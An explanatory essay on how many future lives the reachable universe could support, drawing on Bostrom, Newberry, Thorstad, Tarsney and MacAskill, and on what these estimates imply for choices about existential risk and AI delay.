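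A society that could never make anything permanent could not permanently rule out slavery or a war of extinction. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that the best institution might resist all change except from a few sources that people endorse, such as voting or moral reflection. Their analysis shows that this would be hard to build, because its guardians would have to tell a sincere change of mind from manipulation, and any rule they used for this would have to be interpreted for as long as the institution lasted.

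## How much value is at stake, and what that implies for choices now

If one goal could govern a galaxy for as long as its matter lasts, it is very important which goal that is. Several authors have estimated how much is at stake, usually by counting the lives that the reachable matter and energy could support. Their estimates differ by many powers of ten, mostly because of different assumptions about minds and machines, but the difference hardly affects some decisions.

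### From stars to lives

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated what humanity loses by putting off the settlement of the Virgo Supercluster, the large region of galaxies that includes our own:

1. The supercluster contains about 10^13 stars.
2. A planet-sized computer running on the light of one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, so one at every star would give 10^55.
3. A human brain performs at most about 10^17 operations per second, so the computers could run 10^38 minds at once.
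4. If a life lasts a century, each century of delay loses about 10^38 lives, or some 3 × 10^28 a second. Bostrom rounds this to 10^29.

Bostrom also counts ordinary people, for readers who doubt that a computer could run a mind. With 10^10 of them living around each star, the supercluster would hold 10^23, and the loss would still exceed 10^13 lives a second. The choice between computers and bodies changes the result by a factor of 10^15, more than any other assumption in the paper. Ćirković estimated a higher loss, at least 10^46 lives a century, by assuming that a civilization could use all the order the supercluster is losing. Bostrom thought this too generous for a lower bound, since no known technology comes close to doing this.

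Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) extends the count to the whole reachable universe, for as long as its stars shine. Probes could reach up to about 10^20 stars. Mirrors around a star like the Sun would collect about 4 × 10^26 watts, enough for 10^47 operations per second if each erases one bit at the Landauer limit for room temperature. The 2003 figure allows over 100,000 times that much energy per operation. Together, the stars would power 10^85 operations over 10^18 seconds (about 30 billion years). An emulation (a computer model of a particular brain) might need 10^18 operations per second, or very roughly 10^27 over a hundred years. Dividing gives 10^58 lives. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of online notes on the book, reports the same total. Counting only biological people, with a billion around every tenth star for a billion years, gives 10^35 lives. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020)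 repeat both figures in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*.

Arbital's *Cosmic endowment* uses the older figure of 10^42 operations per second per star, assumes each star shines for a billion years, and estimates about 10^54 years of life, or 10^52 lives of a century each. Most of the difference between this and 10^58 comes from the energy assumed per operation.

*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) bases its estimate on power rather than computing operations. It assumes that a digital mind needs 20 watts, as a human brain does, and that 1 per cent of starlight goes to such minds. The reachable universe could then support about 10^54 lives. Bostrom's emulation runs on about three thousandths of a watt, so the result depends most on how much power each mind needs.

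Newberry mainly asks how many lives to expect, weighting each possible future by its probability. If people stay on Earth, 11 billion lives a century for a million years comes to about 100 trillion. Filling the Solar System would give 10^27. A very sceptical reader might put the chance of that at 1 in 10,000 and rule out anything larger. Newberry reports 10^28 expected lives for this reader, but the stated inputs multiply to only about 10^23. The figure for biological people in the Milky Way also looks about 100,000 times too small, since 2 × 10^19 people at each of 10^11 stars would be 2 × 10^30, not 10^25. Even 10^23 is a billion times the Earth-bound total, so a small chance of settling space still contributes nearly all the expected lives.

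### How far the totals move

The limits on computing from earlier sections show how much the 2014 estimate depends on its assumptions.

| Change to the estimate | Multiplies 10^58 by |
|---|---|
| An emulation needs 10^16 operations per second, as Arbital's count of synapses implies | 100 |
| An emulation needs 10^25, because it must track the chemistry inside each cell | 10^-7 |
| Waste heat goes into today's sky, at 2.7 K | about 100 |
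| Waste heat goes into a sky at 10^-8 K | 3 × 10^10 |
| Reversible computing uses two millionths of a bit per step | 5 × 10^5 |
| The agent converts all of a star's mass, not only its light | about 1,500 |
| Rival civilizations take most of the reachable galaxies | 1/1,000 to 1/400,000 |

Lowering the working temperature can raise the total most. With a sky at the de Sitter temperature, the total would be 10^32 times larger, but only for machines that last about 10^130 years. The number of operations a mind needs can lower the total most, and nobody knows that number well. Combining the worst rows gives about 10^45 lives, and combining the best ones, without reversible computing, gives about 10^73. Reversible computing could add several more powers of ten, but friction may not shrink as machines get colder, so the gains from reversible computing and cooling don't simply multiply.

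### Speed and safety

Bostrom argues that a utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, should prioritize reducing existential risk over advancing technology as fast as possible. He defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could become. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay that people can now cause or prevent lasts years or decades. Lowering existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years, since one percent of a billion years is 10 million years.

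Later cosmology strengthens the argument, because the reachable universe takes some 50 million years to shrink by 1 per cent. The phrase "astronomical waste" has since changed meaning. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, authors now often use it for the cost of extinction or of a flawed expansion, which would be better called "astronomical stakes".

Bostrom's ranking depends on counting people who don't yet exist. On a person-affecting view, an action is good or bad only because of how it affects people who are alive or will exist anyway. If none of them will live to see space settled, extinction mainly deprives each of them of about 40 years of life. Bostrom thinks this makes extinction comparable to poverty and disease, so someone with a person-affecting view should care about existential risk without letting it dominate everything else.

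Delay is harder to justify if some people alive today could benefit from advanced technology, for instance because new medicine stops ageing. About 0.75 per cent of the world's people die each year. If the technology would save everyone still alive when it arrives, and is already likely to arrive safely, then reducing the risk by one percentage point justifies about 16 months of delay, compared with more than 10 million years on the total view. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn add that people who care little about the distant part of their own lives might want the technology to arrive only when they are close to death, because its arrival would be dangerous.

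### What a thermodynamic gain changes

Suppose physicists found a way to get m times as much computing out of every kilogram. Let V be the value of a good long future. Two policies give it with probabilities p and q, and a third raises its probability by d but means giving up a present benefit n. Then

pV > qV exactly when p(mV) > q(mV),

d(mV) > n exactly when d > n/(mV).

Multiplying the value of every long-run outcome by the same factor doesn't change their ranking (first line), but a larger factor lowers the change in probability needed for the long run to outweigh the present (second line). If the present benefit is a million lives saved, the break-even change in probability is 10^-8 for an Earth-bound future of 10^14 lives, 10^-52 for 10^58 lives, and 10^-67 for 10^73.

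Nobody can estimate a policy's effect on extinction to one part in 10^20, let alone 10^52. Once the total passes about 10^30 lives, further gains matter only to someone willing to act on probabilities too small to estimate, which raises the problem of fanaticism again. The number of future lives possible on Earth alone already justifies considerable effort to prevent extinction, so much of the practical case for that effort doesn't depend on settling space.

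A multiplier leaves the ranking of policies unchanged only if it applies equally to every outcome, and thermodynamic gains may not. For example, only a civilization that stayed coordinated for hundreds of billions of years would gain from waiting for a colder sky. Suppose one policy gives a 90 per cent chance of a divided, competitive future, another gives a 10 per cent chance of a coordinated one, and the two futures would otherwise be worth the same. The first policy is better unless thermodynamic gains multiply the value of the coordinated future alone by more than nine. This seems to be the main way in which the physics could change a choice between long-run policies.

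### Value that levels off

All of this assumes that value is proportional to resources, which isn't true of many things people want. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of it would give everyone alive $40,000 a year. It could be crucially important that a state that rich gives 0.1 per cent to the rest of the world rather than nothing, but the difference between 0.1 and 10 per cent might not matter much. Someone whose values all work this way would be nearly as happy with one well-run solar system as with four billion galaxies.

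*No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse in MacAskill's series *Better Futures* (2025), argues that a near-ideal future would not be easy to reach. Their summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), compares the task to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large and the ship is steering towards it. The island is large if many different futures would count as nearly the best possible.

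A good future may still achieve only a small share of the possible value. One reason is that value may be a product of several factors, such as how many beings there are, how well their lives go and how fairly they are treated. A future that scores 80 per cent on each of ten such factors has only 11 per cent of the possible value. Another reason applies if value is proportional to resources. The best use of a kilogram of matter may be worth far more than a typical use, so a pleasant civilization that never looked for the best use could miss nearly all of the possible value.

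Upper limits on value don't necessarily make things easier. Suppose that good and bad are added up separately, that each total levels off, and that one galaxy's worth of either brings its total halfway to the limit. If a civilization with 4.1 billion galaxies devoted four of them to something terrible, the bad total would reach 80 per cent of its maximum and cancel most of the good, even though the civilization misused only about a billionth of its resources.

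The reply refutes complacency, but it doesn't make the astronomical totals matter again. On a view that puts a low limit on total value, 10^58 lives and 10^73 lives are worth almost the same, and what happens in the worst parts of the future matters more than the future's size.

### Whether the future lasts

Thorstad (2023) argues in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that the usual calculations overstate the value of reducing risk, because they use the total risk over all time instead of the risk in each period, leave out the risks that remain after one is dealt with, and leave out how populations grow.

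Raising humanity's chance of lasting a billion years from nothing to 1 per cent sounds modest, but it requires the risk in an average century to fall below about one in two million. Background risk matters just as much. If the risk is r in every century and each century that people survive is worth v, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r.

If people remove all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, the expected value of the future rises to v/r. The gain is v, the value of one century, whatever r is. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, the expected future grows from four centuries to five. The figure of 10^58 possible lives does not affect the calculation.

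*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) replies that the risk may not stay constant. If humanity has even a one in a thousand chance of getting through the present danger and reaching a state of almost no risk, a future of 10^52 lives still has an expected size of 10^49. The arithmetic is correct, so the disagreement is about whether such a state is possible. Distant colonies would lower the risk, except from a danger that reaches all of them at once.

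Tarsney raises the related worry that our influence will fade even if civilization lasts. In his model, later events can make today's efforts irrelevant. A disaster averted now may happen anyway in a thousand years, or another species may eventually fill the place of one that died out. If such events occur at a rate r per year, the chance that today's choice still matters after t years is e^(−rt). Settled space grows as t³, so the total influence is proportional to

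∫ t³e^(−rt) dt = 6/r⁴.

Cutting the rate to a tenth multiplies the stakes by 10,000. According to an online *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, if settlers need 1,000 years to fill each planet before moving on, reducing existential risk is the better choice in Tarsney's model only while the risk stays below about 0.145 per cent a century. At that rate the curve peaks after about 200,000 years, when light would have crossed our galaxy only about twice, so other galaxies would contribute almost nothing. The case for astronomical stakes therefore depends on the rate falling over time, as it might once colonies are too far apart to interfere with one another.

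The doomsday argument questions large futures on purely statistical grounds. About 10^11 people have been born so far. If 10^58 lives were to come, we would be among the first 10^-47 of all people, which seems too unlikely to believe. Newberry points out that some philosophers accept the self-indication assumption, on which our existence is itself evidence of a larger population, and that the two effects cancel exactly. Even without that assumption, the argument gives a 1/k chance that the final population will be more than k times the number born so far. That chance shrinks so slowly as k grows that the expected population is infinite. The argument is therefore better used to caution against confidence in a vast future than to justify ignoring the possibility.

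### Whether more lives would be better

Some people reject adding up the value of possible lives, perhaps because they care about the average quality of life or believe that nobody is wronged by never being born. Many people think we have a duty not to create miserable people but no duty to create happy ones. On that view, a larger future could add very little value but a great deal of harm.

Even on an ordinary total view, a large future can be bad overall. If a suffering life is ten times as bad as a happy one is good, the total is negative once more than about 9 per cent of lives are bad. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn describe how this might happen. Digital workers may be easy to copy, and competition could erode their protections because places that protect them would be at a disadvantage. They use the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of minds inside computers, where it would be hard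 to see. Carl Shulman asked in the title of a 2012 post whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient. If they are, the same kilogram could produce as much of either, and the balance would depend entirely on what those in control wanted.

Thermodynamics has no bearing on whether the future's total value is positive or negative. A colder sky or a better computer multiplies bad lives along with good ones, so someone who expects a bad future should want these gains to be small. On nearly all of these views, reducing the chance that the future goes badly is still worthwhile, even if making the future longer is not.

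### Comparing AI outcomes

| Comparison | What decides it | Does the physics matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction against present harms | Whether possible lives count, and how long civilization would last | Up to a point; very little above about 10^30 lives |
| Extinction against control by a misaligned AI | Whether the AI's projects have any value, and who else would use the resources | Rivals matter; the cost of computing does not |
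| A mediocre lasting order against a much better one | Whether value levels off | Yes, if the order cannot expand or wait for the cold |
| A few years' delay against lower risk | The dangers during the delay, and whether living people count for more | No |

If a plague killed everyone, the galaxies would remain for others to use. In the model by Hanson and colleagues, neighbouring civilizations would fill most of our region within a few billion years. An AI that wiped out humanity and then expanded would take that space instead. Someone who thinks alien civilizations would probably do something worthwhile with it, and that the AI would not, should consider the AI a worse outcome than the plague. If the AI's own minds had good lives, the AI could be the better outcome. A resource-linear agent with worthless goals would get the full benefit of a colder universe, but that benefit would have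 no value for us.

Views of value diverge most over a mediocre order. A permanent world government that never left Earth might oversee 10^14 decent lives. If value is linear in the number of such lives, that is one part in 10^44 of what was possible, hardly different from extinction. If value levels off early, that future could be nearly as good as any other. An order that settled the galaxies but achieved a tenth of the possible value per kilogram would lose 90 per cent of the possible value, however much matter was available.

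MacAskill uses this to argue that improving the future deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose the chance of survival is 80 per cent and a surviving civilization achieves on average 10 per cent of what it could. The expected value is then 8 per cent of the maximum. Making survival certain would raise it to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points, while making every surviving future ideal would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows how to make futures ideal, but the comparison does not depend on the total number of possible lives.

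People often have to choose whether to slow AI development. Newberry considers a million years a reasonable estimate of how long humanity would survive natural dangers alone, which implies an extinction risk of about one in a million a year. If advanced AI would eventually remove such dangers, each year of delay loses over 5,000 times as much expected value to asteroids and volcanoes as to the expansion of space, and wars and engineered diseases probably add far more. If the dangers AI would remove came to 0.01 per cent a year, a ten-year pause would have to make AI safer by more than 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. Whether it would depends on engineering and politics, not on the number of stars in the universe.
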